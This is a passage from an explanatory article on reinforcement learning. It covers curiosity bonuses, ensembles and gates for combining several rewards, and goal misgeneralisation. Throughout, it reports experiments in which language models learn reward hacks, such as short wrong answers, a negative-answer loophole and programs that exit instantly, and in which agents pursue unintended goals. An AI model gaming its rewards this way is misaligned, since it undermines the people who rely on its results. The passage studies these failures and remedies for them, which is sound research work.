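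That method maximises the sum of the task reward and the bonus, under the constraint that the agent must earn as much task reward as the best policy that ignores the bonus. Nobody knows that best policy in advance, so a second policy, trained on the task reward alone, stands in for it. A Lagrange multiplier increases the weight on the task reward when the curious policy earns less of it than the second policy, and decreases the weight when it earns more. On the map with the dots, the weight fell until the agent began to find the goal, then rose.

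Chen and colleagues tested this on 61 Atari games and measured the chance that one method beats another in a randomly chosen game:

| Comparison | Chance of a higher score |
|---|---|
| Plain bonus against no bonus | 49 per cent |
| Constrained bonus against no bonus | 65 per cent |
| Constrained bonus against annealed bonus | 59 per cent |

The plain bonus was thus no better than none, which agrees with Ali Taïga and colleagues' findings. The constraint made the bonus useful more often than not, but far from always. In the games where curiosity helped most, the constrained version's average was only slightly higher than the plain bonus's, well within the margin of error. The constraint mainly helped by stopping curiosity from doing harm where the agent didn't need it. Results with another kind of bonus, based on predicting the effects of actions, were less consistent.

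### Exploration as its own objective

Chen and colleagues also trained separate exploring and exploiting policies without the constraint, penalising the exploring policy for diverging from the exploiting one. This was no better overall than the plain bonus. It did very badly in the games where curiosity mattered most, probably because staying close to a policy that has never found a reward makes it harder to find one.

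*Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (Morere and Ramos, 2020) uses one policy but two value estimates. Q predicts future task reward, U predicts future exploration reward, and the agent takes the action with the largest Q + κU. The weight κ (kappa) plays the same role as β, but it applies when the agent chooses an action rather than when it learns. An engineer can set κ to zero at any time, and the agent will then pursue only the task. With an ordinary bonus, past novelty rewards still affect the value estimates after the bonus is removed, so the agent may keep seeking those rewards until it has relearned the values.

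In one test, agents had to cross a grid without falling off a cliff. When the researchers stopped exploration after 30 episodes, the agent with two estimates kept performing well, while the performance of the agent with a summed reward collapsed. They also stopped all learning at that point, which put the second agent at a disadvantage because it could not correct its values.

In another test, a taxi had to collect and deliver a passenger, and exploration stopped once the agent had reached a target score. Both methods reached the target about nine times in ten. The agent with separate estimates took 111 episodes on average to reach it, and the agent with the summed reward took 242. After exploration stopped, the first agent averaged a score of 0.08 and the second −33.26. These worlds are small enough for a table to hold every value, so the results are good evidence about the mechanism but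 provide little evidence about large networks.

An animal gets the same advantage from separate estimates for food and water when its needs change. The need for exploration always changes, because a learner has more to discover at the start than at the end.

### Curiosity in language models

Language models also have an exploration problem. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that many reasoning tasks reward only the final answer. Training can also make a model settle too early on one way of answering.

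Engineers can't easily reuse the bonuses from video games. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, tried counting types of response by converting each response into a short code, but most responses got the same code or a neighbouring one. They instead used *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a response is under the model that wrote it. Their bonus is the average of −log(probability) over the pieces of text in the response. The bonus is 0.11 if the model gave every piece a probability of 0.9, and 0.69 if it gave every piece a probability of 0.5.

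A language model can earn this bonus by generating random text, which is its equivalent of watching a noisy television. Dai and colleagues warn that an unlimited bonus could reward surprising text of poor quality, so they cap it at a fraction of the task reward and reduce its weight during training. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1 and the cap is one half, a wrong answer scores at most −0.5, however surprising it is.

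The team reports a gain of about 3 percentage points over standard training, or about one more correct answer, on AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 questions per year. They also found that the bonus reduced a side effect of standard training, in which the model's confidence gradually stopped matching its accuracy.

Small bonuses can still cause trouble when training compares responses within a group. Suppose all eight responses to a prompt are correct and earn 1, and four of them also get a novelty bonus of 0.02. The average reward is 1.01 and the standard deviation is 0.01. The algorithm subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the four responses with the bonus score +1 and the other four score −1. They would get the same scores if the second four had been wrong. Capping the bonus doesn't prevent this, because the division magnifies whatever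 differences remain.

*ExTra* (2026) identifies this problem and adds the novelty reward after the division instead. In the example, the division would leave all eight correct responses at zero, and the novel ones would then gain 0.02. *ExTra* also gives the bonus only for correct answers, so a model can't get it by failing in new ways. But the model can still get a bonus for finding new kinds of wrong answers if the verifier accepts them.

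Random network distillation has done less well in this setting. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) applied it to coding tasks, rewarding novel outputs when the model failed, and got worse results than with no bonus. The paper was promoting a different method, so this one may not have been tuned carefully. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) argues that such methods need extra networks that complicate training at scale, and instead calculates novelty from the language model's own internal representations.

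Another approach rewards uncertainty rather than novelty. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds a capped term for *entropy* and reports substantial improvements. Entropy is high when the model's probabilities for the next piece of text are spread over many options. Dai and colleagues object that entropy doesn't depend on which option the model chooses, so it can't single out a confident mistake. None of these results shows that curiosity reliably helps language models. The successful versions all keep the bonus small, restrict it to correct answers or do both, which suggests that their designers see a risk that the bonus will distract the model, as happened with agents in Atari games.

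### Novelty as a reason for caution

In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained with random network distillation repeatedly jumps over a skull. Normal mice are wary of new objects, but mice without dopamine in the tail of the striatum stay closer to them. If that dopamine were a curiosity bonus, mice without it should stay farther away.

Some evidence counts against the idea that engineers are copying the brain when they add a positive reward for anything new, but it doesn't rule out such a bonus in the brain. Monkeys chose to get information about their drinks early, and dopamine released in the nucleus accumbens in response to novelty affects later learning. An engineer could imitate the accumbens signal by making an agent learn faster from unfamiliar states without rewarding it for visiting them. Novelty would then change the speed of learning but not the reward, so the best policy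 would stay the same.

The mouse's caution also reflects its circumstances. A game-playing agent restarts when it dies, so its designers may want it to die often if it learns something each time. A delivery robot that meets an unfamiliar machine is in a situation more like the mouse's, and a new object might reasonably carry a penalty at first that fades after harmless encounters. But the robot would also need a reason to go back, such as the mice's thirst in the monster task, or it could stay away permanently.

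## Whether several reward channels are harder or easier to exploit

Any extra reward, such as a curiosity bonus, can distract a learner by giving it something else to collect. But engineers also add rewards to make exploitation harder, hoping that a trick that exploits one reward will fail on another. Whether extra rewards help or hurt depends largely on what they measure.

Suppose a company trains a language model to answer questions correctly. It could use five reward models that each estimate correctness, so that a wrong answer has to score well on all of them. Or it could add a reward for brevity, which contains no information about whether an answer is right. The brevity reward can't reveal a mistake in the correctness score, and it also rewards short wrong answers. The five models all measure one goal, whereas correctness and brevity are different goals, like the helpfulness and harmlessness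 scores in Safe RLHF.

### Five estimates of one thing

Suppose a good answer has a true quality of 5 and a bad one 2. Each reward model scores the good answer correctly but has a one-in-ten chance of giving the bad answer a score of 10. The table shows how often the bad answer outscores the good one.

| Rule | Models err independently | Models all err together |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 10 per cent | 10 per cent |
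| Average of five | 8 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Lowest of five | 0.001 per cent | 10 per cent |

The lowest score is wrong only if all five models err, which has a probability of 0.1⁵, or 0.001 per cent, when their errors are independent. The average does much worse here because two mistaken scores of 10 are enough to raise it to 5.2. The average does better when errors are small. If a mistaken model gives the bad answer 6 instead of 10, at least four of the five must err before the average exceeds 5, which has a probability of about 0.05 per cent.

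None of this helps if the models share the same errors. If all five learned from people who were impressed by confident answers, they will probably all give a confident wrong answer too high a score.

Training also makes rare errors more important than they look. If a run samples a million bad answers, about ten would fool all five independent models, and training would then reinforce them. Taking the lowest score can underrate good answers, too. If each model has a one-in-ten chance of scoring the good answer as 1, at least one of the five will do so 41 per cent of the time.

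### Ensembles of reward models

Researchers call a set of reward models an *ensemble*. In the 2024 conference paper *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Thomas Coste and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model as a stand-in for true quality and trained small reward models to imitate its judgements, a quarter of which they reversed to mimic human disagreement. They then combined the small models' scores cautiously, for example by taking the lowest score or subtracting a penalty when the models disagreed. When a system chose the best of many responses, these methods almost eliminated overoptimization, in which higher scores begin to mean lower gold quality. In reinforcement learning they reduced it, and adding a small penalty for drifting from the original model prevented it. But the gold model was itself a reward model, so errors shared by all such models wouldn't show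 up in the experiment.

In *Helping or Herding?*, also from 2024, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues looked for errors that reward models share. Models that differed only in their final training made similar mistakes. Ensembles worked better when each member's general training on text had also started from a different random state, but they still didn't prevent every hack. On a test of helpfulness, for example, the trained model increasingly answered in lists because every reward model in the ensemble gave lists higher scores.

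A newer experiment with image generators shows how hard it is to tell in advance which measurements have different errors. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, tested how often four reward models agreed with people about which of two pictures was better. CLIP, which scores the match between a picture and its text, agreed 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. HPS agreed 73 per cent of the time, and ICT and HP both agreed about 88 per cent of the time. The team then trained an image generator on CLIP alone. After 400 steps the scores had changed as follows:

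| Reward model | Change in score |
|---|---|
| CLIP (used in training) | +7.3 per cent |
| ICT | +6.2 per cent |
| HPS | −2.8 per cent |
| HP | −4.4 per cent |

Either HPS or HP would have shown an engineer that people were likely to prefer the earlier pictures. ICT would not have, even though it normally predicts people's preferences as well as HP does. ICT scores how well a picture matches its text, and that match may really have improved. A measurement's accuracy on ordinary pictures is therefore a poor guide to whether it will reveal a particular hack.

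Ba and colleagues argue that weak reward models make hacking more likely even when combined with others. In their system, a vision-language model checks for early signs of damage, removes the reward responsible and returns training to an earlier checkpoint. The system also sets a separate target for each prompt, since some prompts allow much higher scores than others. Human judges preferred its pictures to those of competing methods nearly 80 per cent of the time. However, only 17 per cent of its pictures beat the baseline on all four rewards.

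### How a sum hides what earned it

Most language-model training that combines different goals now uses *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), the group-comparison method described earlier, or one of its variants. How strongly training encourages or discourages a response depends on its *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

With several rewards, engineers usually add them up before making this calculation.

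Suppose a model writes four answers, and each earns 1 point if it is right and 1 point if it is short. One answer is right but long, two are wrong but short, and one is wrong and long. The summed rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.

| Answer | Right | Short | Advantage if rewards are summed first | Advantage if each reward is rescaled first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and long | 1 | 0 | +0.58 | +0.73 |
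| Wrong and short | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| Wrong and short | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

When the rewards are summed first, the right answer and each of the two short wrong answers get the same advantage, so training pushes twice as hard towards the wrong answers combined as towards the right one.

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose the variant used in the last column. It calculates an advantage for each reward separately and then adds the advantages. A final step, left out of the table, rescales the totals across the whole training batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. In this group, being right is rarer than being short, so it earns a larger advantage. But the two short wrong answers still get a combined 0.84, more than the right answer's 0.73.

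Separate rescaling can even lose the distinction completely. If every answer in a group is either right or short, but never both, the answers that score above average on one reward score below average on the other by exactly the same amount. With equal weights, all the advantages then cancel to zero. Liu and colleagues present a three-answer group like this as a case where their method preserves a difference, but their formula gives zero for all three answers. A proof by Li and colleagues confirms that this always happens in such groups with two pass-or-fail rewards.

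Information is lost with continuous rewards as well as pass-or-fail ones. In *BalCapRLa*, a paper on training models to caption images, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove that when continuous rewards are summed first, GRPO can't distinguish two responses with the same total, even if their individual rewards differ.

### Higher reward, lower accuracy

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics problems with three equally weighted rewards, for accuracy, correct format and keeping within a length limit. In one run, the model learned to write short, neatly formatted wrong answers. Between steps 35 and 40, the summed reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together, calculated by subtracting accuracy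 from the total, rose from 1.187 to 1.883 out of a maximum of 2.

This result could occur even without a faulty reward, because format and length were easier to learn than mathematics. Once the model had learned them, most groups contained few or no correct answers, so it had little from which to learn accuracy.

The team's remedy is to change the weights during training. A reward gets more weight if its average is lower than the others', if it is unstable, or if it has stopped improving. Suppose accuracy averages 0.1 while format and length each average 0.95. With the team's default settings and only the first criterion, the weights are about 2.6 for accuracy and 0.2 for each of the others. A wrong answer with perfect format and length then gets a total reward of 0.4 instead of 2.

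The next table gives average scores out of 100 on three sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Changing weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | None | 8.5 | 19.9 | 68.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Fixed equal weights | 15.9 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
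| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Changing weights | 18.6 | 97.2 | 97.1 |

Training with fixed reward weights made Qwen3-4B much worse at mathematics. Adjusting the weights during training raised its accuracy above the starting level, but its format and length scores were each about 25 points lower than with fixed weights. On DeepSeek-Math-7B, the gain in accuracy was smaller, and the format and length scores barely fell. Yuan and colleagues attribute Qwen3-4B's lower scores mainly to hard problems, on which it wrote longer solutions and more often ran out of space before finishing them in the required format.

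The remedy lowered Qwen3-4B's plain average across the three scores from 75.4 to 66.8. This counts as an improvement only because accuracy matters more than format, and the method has no information about that. The method raises the weight of whichever reward is behind, so a broken format checker that rejected almost everything would get most of the weight. The team acknowledges that adjusting the weights doesn't validate the rewards.

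The experiment also doesn't show whether a well-chosen fixed weighting would have been enough. The team tried one, with 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 each for format and length, and accuracy rose only to 45.9. But at those weights, a correct answer that fails on both format and length gets the same reward as a wrong answer that passes on both.

### Why the easier reward wins

Li and colleagues explain the takeover with a model that has one prompt and three possible actions, one of which earns no reward. The *easy* action, such as a quick guess, is always short and is correct with probability η (eta). The *careful* action, such as working through the problem, is correct and short with probability η. Otherwise, it is correct but not short with probability ρ (rho). η measures how compatible the two rewards are, and ρ measures how reliably careful work succeeds.

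With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, careful work is correct 91 per cent of the time and a guess only 10 per cent of the time:

| | Easy action | Careful action |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of correct and short | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Chance of correct only | 0 | 0.81 |
| Chance of short only | 0.90 | 0 |
| Chance of neither | 0 | 0.09 |
| Average sum of the two rewards | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Average if correctness has weight 0.9 and brevity 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.829 |

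The easy action's total reward is higher by 0.09, although it is far worse for anyone who cares mainly about correct answers. In general, its lead is (1 − η)(1 − ρ), so it wins whenever both probabilities are below 1. The easy action is always brief, while even the careful action is sometimes incorrect, and that small difference in reliability is enough for the easy action to win.

Li and colleagues prove that GRPO then ends up choosing the easy action every time, even if the model starts out strongly favouring the careful one. The result covers any *symmetric* rule, one that gives the same credit whichever reward the model earned, as long as one reward earns more credit than none. In a calculation that started with a 45 per cent chance of the careful action and a 5 per cent chance of the easy one, the careful action became more common at first, so an engineer who checked only the early part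 of training would have seen correctness improve. The easy action overtook it later and reached 99 per cent after 10,235 updates.

The learner did what its single summed reward specified. That reward scores a short wrong answer as highly as a long right one, which is fine if the designer values them equally. But with ρ = 0.9, any designer who values correctness more than about 1.1 times as much as brevity ends up with the worse action.

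Giving correctness a larger weight would solve the problem for a learner that maximised the average reward exactly, but it may not under GRPO. On a hard prompt, all eight answers in a group might be wrong, two of them short and six long. If brevity has a weight of 0.1, the short answers get a reward of 0.1 and the long ones get 0. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the short answers get an advantage of +1.73, the same as if brevity had a weight of 1. The same division magnified tiny novelty bonuses. When ρ is 0.3, Li and colleagues found starting points from which the easy action won at every weight they tried, down to a thousandth of the weight on correctness.

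### A gate instead of a sum

The mild form of priority that credits a secondary reward only when the primary one is met is called a *gate*. The version that Li and colleagues use is:

reward = P × (1 + λA) / (1 + λ)

P is 1 if the answer is correct, and A is 1 if it is short; otherwise each is 0. With λ = 1, the reward is 1 for a correct, short answer, 0.5 for a correct, long answer, and 0 for a wrong answer. In the example with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the average reward is now 0.505 for the careful action and 0.1 for the easy action. In the group of four answers, the correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each.

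They prove that GRPO with this reward always ends up with the careful action, from any starting point and for any positive λ, as long as careful work sometimes succeeds where a guess would not. The gate isn't new, since Liu and colleagues tested a length reward that counts only for correct answers and credit the idea to earlier work. Adding that reward to the correctness reward gives totals of 2, 1 and 0, which match those of the λ = 1 gate except for a factor of 2 that GRPO removes.

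The minimum of the two rewards is stricter than the gate, since it rewards only answers that are both correct and short. In the model, both actions produce such answers 10 per cent of the time, so the minimum gives the learner no reason to prefer careful work. Taking the lowest score is sensible for five measurements of correctness, since a good answer should pass them all, but it works badly here because a good answer to a hard problem often can't be short.

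To choose the primary reward, Li and colleagues propose briefly training a copy of the model on each reward alone and picking the reward that changes the model least. They measure the change by how improbable the trained model's responses would have been under the original. A model that exploits a shortcut tends to produce text that the original almost never wrote, such as the same bare answer to every question. In their experiments on the Qwen models, training on the secondary reward changed the model 2.8 to 23 times as much as training on correctness did, so the procedure chose correctness every time.

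This result is weaker than it sounds, because everyone already knew that correctness was the main goal. Training on a reward that the original model already earns on nearly every response would hardly change the model, so the procedure would choose that reward even if it were trivial. Li and colleagues accept that a small change does not guarantee that a reward matches what people want.

### The collapse in real models

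Li and colleagues tested the theory by training models on mathematics problems with a reward for correctness and one of two secondary rewards. The first rewarded answers under 200 tokens, the small pieces of text a model writes one at a time. The second was a deliberate loophole that rewarded any negative final answer, although the correct answer is negative in only about 5 per cent of the problems. The table shows the share of new problems on which at least one of four attempts was correct.

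| Training reward | Qwen3-1.7B, brevity | Qwen3-1.7B, negative answers | Qwen3-4B, brevity | Qwen3-4B, negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Equal sum | 0.138 | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.040 | 0.213 | 0.616 |
| Minimum | 0.142 | 0.387 | 0.219 | 0.051 |
| Constraint with a changing penalty | 0.140 | 0.035 | 0.222 | 0.040 |
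| MO-GRPO | 0.151 | 0.033 | 0.217 | 0.021 |
| Gate | 0.453 | 0.494 | 0.581 | 0.632 |

Yuki Ichihara and colleagues developed MO-GRPO, which rescales each reward separately, much as *GDPO* does. With the brevity reward, MO-GRPO and most of the other failed methods produced answers nine tokens long, just enough for a guess. With the loophole, MO-GRPO produced negative answers almost every time. The gate produced results close to those of training on correctness alone. With the brevity reward, it also shortened answers by 33 per cent on the smaller model and 44 per cent on the larger one.

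The 0.9 and 0.1 weights worked on the larger model with the loophole but failed in the other three cases. On the smaller model, the team tried five weights for the loophole, from 0.1 to 0.5, and found that lower weights only delayed the collapse.

The constraint is the most surprising failure. It was based on the method of Moskovitz and colleagues and required at least half of the answers to earn the secondary reward, whose weight fell once they did. The weight reached zero within about twenty steps of the model meeting this requirement, and from then on the model trained on correctness alone. The model never recovered, because it wrote only nine-token guesses and no longer produced the longer solutions that training would need to reinforce. A secondary reward can therefore do lasting damage even if engineers remove it early.

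The results were similar for programming. When a second reward went to programs that finished within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could do, Qwen3-1.7B learned to write programs that exited immediately. After training on the sum of the two rewards, it solved none of the new problems, compared with 32.5 per cent after training on correctness alone and 33.5 per cent with the gate. The loophole also ruined correctness under summed rewards in two Llama models and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, so the problem isn't confined to very small models.

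The Qwen3-4B model scored only 0.076 before training, probably because its answers averaged 497 tokens and many were cut off at the 512-token limit. A designer who could use only answers that were both correct and short would prefer training on the sum to training on correctness alone. On Qwen3-4B, 20.7 per cent of answers met both requirements after training on the sum, compared with 11.8 per cent after training on correctness. The model trained on the sum reached this figure by guessing, and training with the gate produced a higher one, 33.2 per cent.

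### What the proof leaves out

The proof covers one prompt, two pass-or-fail rewards and three actions, and it follows the average update instead of the random updates of a real training run. A real language model uses the same network for every prompt, so what it learns on one affects the others. The proof also assumes that the easy action always earns its reward, which is more realistic for brevity than for most other goals.

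The proof establishes where training ends but not how long it takes. As η or ρ approaches 1, the easy action's lead shrinks and its takeover slows. In one calculation with η = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, the takeover took about a million updates, and a real training run might end long before that. If ρ is exactly 1, neither action has a lead, and whichever is more common at the start takes over.

The theorem does not cover MO-GRPO, because when each reward is rescaled separately, a response's advantage depends on which reward it earned. With groups of eight and ρ = 0.9, calculations by Li and colleagues show that MO-GRPO can keep the careful action if η is above 0.18. Below that, it switches to the easy action, and at η = 0.1 it does so sooner than GRPO. Above the threshold, the result still depends on the starting mix of actions. At η = 0.2, training that started with 5 per cent easy and 45 per cent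 careful actions kept the careful action, while training that started with 20 per cent easy and 50 per cent careful switched to the easy one.

### When separate rescaling helps

These calculations help explain why other teams report better results from rescaling each reward separately. Liu and colleagues trained models on mathematics with one reward for correctness and another for answers of at most 4,000 tokens, a much looser limit than 200. Before training, about three-quarters of DeepSeek-R1-7B's answers to a standard set of problems were already within the 4,000-token limit, so correct answers could often earn both rewards.

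On AIME, a harder set of competition problems, that model gave these results:

| Training | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 per cent | 85.6 per cent |
| GRPO on the sum | 50.2 per cent | 2.1 per cent |
| Separate rescaling | 53.1 per cent | 0.2 per cent |
| GRPO with the gate | 53.3 per cent | 29.2 per cent |
| Separate rescaling with the gate | 57.7 per cent | 12.3 per cent |

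Separate rescaling reduced accuracy less than GRPO did, but only combining it with the gate raised accuracy above that of the untrained model. The gated versions also exceeded the length limit more often, because wrong answers no longer received any reward for being short.

With either method, a smaller DeepSeek model learned the length reward within about 100 steps, and its accuracy fell at first. Accuracy then recovered and kept rising with separate rescaling, but with GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps. Lowering the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed the 7B model's behaviour. After the team added the gate, changing the weight had a steadier effect.

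A simpler change is to stop dividing by the standard deviation, since that division erases small weights. Liu and colleagues tried this on a task that required a model to call software tools in a fixed format. The model learned to choose the right tools, but 0 per cent of its responses followed the format, compared with 76 per cent under ordinary GRPO and 81 per cent under separate rescaling.

Yuan and colleagues also tested separate rescaling with their three fixed rewards. It raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 37.5 to 52.5, still below the 55.9 the model had scored before training. Adding their changing weights raised it to 57.2, but the same weights with ordinary GRPO gave 60.7. Separate rescaling therefore seems to reduce the damage from an easy reward, but can't be relied on to prevent it.

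### When a second goal blocks a shortcut

The text experiments pair a hard reward with one that is easier to earn. A second reward can instead make hacking harder if the shortcut to one reward lowers the other. For example, an image-captioning model rewarded for covering everything in a picture can write endless captions, and one rewarded only for accuracy can write a single safe sentence. Rewarding both makes each shortcut less effective.

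Ye and colleagues trained an image-captioning model with combined rewards for accuracy, coverage and good writing. They compared it with CapRL-3B, an earlier model trained to write captions that help a reader answer questions about the picture. Both started from the same model, which scored 70.0 on question answering and −34.0 in comparisons of overall caption quality, with captions averaging 131 tokens. CapRL-3B raised the question-answering score to 82.6, but its captions averaged 403 tokens and its quality score fell to −50.6. The model with three rewards raised the question-answering score only to 75.0, but its quality score rose to −3.8. The two models also had different training data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

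Such protection may not last. In Liang and colleagues' image generator, a second reward only delayed the loss of backgrounds, so they recommend stopping training early. A preference reward can also be exploited, since a generator trained on one tends to settle on a few styles and colours. The evidence is a set of sample pictures, with no count of how often each kind of hack occurred.

The same team tried penalising the generator for drifting from its original behaviour, the usual remedy for reward hacking. The penalty slowed the rise in reward, but the pictures had similar faults once the reward reached the same level as without it. Ba and colleagues' method did well on images but collapsed when Li and colleagues adapted it to mathematics, scoring 0.032 with the loophole on the smaller model. The adaptation kept only part of the original system, so the full system might have done better.

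### Which arrangement to choose

Several reward channels can be harder or easier to exploit than one, depending on how independent their errors are, how much easier one channel is to exploit than another, and how engineers combine them.

| Rule | Several measurements of one goal | Rewards for different goals |
|---|---|---|
| Sum or average | Reduces small independent errors, but not shared ones | The easier reward can take over |
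| Minimum | A hack has to fool every measurement, but one false alarm can sink a good answer | A correct answer earns nothing if it fails on the secondary goal |
| Gate | Relies entirely on the measurement chosen as the gate | Protects the main goal, if its measurement is sound |

Simply adding the rewards for different goals is reasonable when they rise together. Yuan and colleagues found this with rewards for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, where fixed equal weights scored 78.9 on Qwen3-4B and changing weights scored only 79.5. However, the same reward model was used for training and scoring, so the scores would not have revealed a hack that exploited its flaws.

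The gate is the best-supported option when one goal is much easier than another, but it can't correct a faulty measurement of the main goal. In the digit task, where the verifier checked only the last pair, a gate would give full reward to a short answer that got only that pair right. Five copies of that verifier would miss the same errors and add no protection. Five verifiers that each checked a different pair would miss different errors, and requiring an answer to pass all five would catch any mistake in those pairs. That combined check could serve as the gate, rewarding brevity only when an answer passed. None of these experiments tested an ensemble and a gate together.

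## Whether several reward channels make learned goals more robust

A system can get a perfect score in training and still have learned the wrong goal, like the delivery robot that always drives north. Some people hope that several reward channels would help by giving a system several goals that limit one another.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which the player jumps past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10, and nothing else earned any. When the team put the coin somewhere else, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system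 keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue something its designer didn't intend.

The agents had an actor and a critic, and the critic made a different mistake. It gave a high value to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. The team then built levels with an end wall the agent could pass through. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The actor had apparently learned to go right and the critic to value the wall, although only the coin had ever earned a reward.

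Separate critics are therefore an unreliable guide to an agent's goals, even when every reward is correct.

Which wrong goal an agent learns depends partly on what its network learns easily. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The training reward was consistent with pursuing either the colour or the shape, but the agent went for the gem 89 per cent of the time.

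### Why splitting the reward doesn't help

Suppose an engineer gives the CoinRun agent a vector reward in which one entry gives 10 points for the coin and another gives 1 point for reaching the end of the level. The table shows what two policies would earn, assuming each level ends when the agent takes the coin.

| Policy | Training level (coin, end) | Level with the coin in the middle (coin, end) |
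|---|---|---|
| Seek the coin | (10, 1) | (10, 0) |
| Go right and ignore the coin | (10, 1) | (0, 1) |

Both policies earn rewards of (10, 1) on every training level. Any rule applied to those two numbers, such as a weighted sum, a minimum, a gate or a strict priority, will therefore score the policies equally. Adding a third channel changes nothing unless the two policies earn different amounts of it somewhere in training.

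An engineer could create such a difference by scattering extra coins along the route, so that an agent that ignored coins would miss some. But a single reward that counted all the coins would then work too, because the extra coins separate the two goals whether or not their points go into a separate channel.

### Levels that separate the goals

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents went for it much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each training level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere. But a little variety wasn't enough in a maze where the cheese was always near one corner. Agents kept using that location as a guide until the researchers spread the cheese over a fairly large area.

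Rare exceptions may fail to correct an agent because they lower its average reward so little. Suppose an agent that always goes right gets a reward of 10 on ordinary levels and 0 on levels where the coin has moved. If the coin has moved in 1 per cent of levels, this agent averages 9.9, while an agent that seeks the coin averages 10. Training may stop before it closes a gap that small.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short. An agent's *regret* on a level is the best possible return minus the return the agent gets:

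regret on an ordinary level = 10 − 10 = 0

regret on a level with a moved coin = 10 − 0 = 10

A program that selects for high regret will therefore choose more levels with moved coins. If they become half of the training levels, going right averages only 5, which creates strong pressure to change the agent. The ideal policy has the lowest possible worst-case regret, a criterion the paper calls *minimax expected regret*. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if the agent can observe the whole level, any policy within ε of this ideal also scores within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the available levels. Ordinary training has no such guarantee when the levels that distinguish the goals are rare enough.

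The experiments used three small maze games. The cheese was usually in a corner in one game and on a dish in another. In the third, the agent collected keys to open chests, and only the chests earned a reward. Ordinary training led to the wrong goal in the corner and chest games unless about 10 per cent of levels distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one. In the dish game, about 1 per cent was enough. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods worked at 1 per cent, and some worked at lower percentages.

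The best method also edited levels to make new ones, and it calculated the highest possible return exactly. It stayed robust in all three games at every nonzero share the team tried, down to one level in 100,000. Exact calculation is rarely possible outside small games. When the method had to estimate the highest return from the agent's own past results, it did worse than ordinary training in the chest game, probably because agents rarely opened enough chests by chance to show how high the return could be.

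Regret-based training also needs levels that separate the goals, and the program must be able to create them if the original levels include none. The reward must also be correct on those unusual levels. For the delivery robot, that means a simulator that can move the loading bay and still recognise a correct delivery. The method does not require a vector reward. The agent still learns from a single number, and regret is an auxiliary signal that affects only which levels it trains on.

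### Keeping two guesses about the reward

If engineers can't get a correct reward for unusual levels, they can have the system keep more than one guess about what the reward was for. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on *CoinRun* levels with the coin at the right and let it explore 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without reward. Their algorithm compared images from the two sets of levels and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

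The team then tried two ways of using the candidates. One agent maximised the average of the two. For the other, a person looked at two images, one that scored highly under each candidate, and chose the correct candidate. Each agent played 50,000 new levels.

| Agent | Levels where it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.5 per cent |
| Standard training | 59.1 per cent |
| Average of both candidates | 65.4 per cent |
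| One human choice between the candidates | 71.7 per cent |

An agent that only moves right runs into the coin more than half the time, so the standard agent's score of 59.1 per cent doesn't show that it had learned to pursue the coin. With the human choice, the agent scored 12.6 percentage points higher but still missed more than a quarter of the coins. Some of that improvement could have come from practice, because the new agents had seen the changed levels and the standard agent hadn't. The algorithm belongs to a company, Aligned AI, so others can't easily check the result.

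Of these experiments, this one comes closest to supporting the idea that several rewards make goals more robust. But its two candidates are competing guesses about one goal, whereas a designer who rewards speed and safety wants both. The candidates were useful because they disagreed in the new levels, so a person could choose between them. Vamplew and colleagues want a system to ask for help when it is unsure how to weigh its objectives. Armstrong's team applied a similar idea to uncertainty about what the objective is.

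### Language models with several bounded goals

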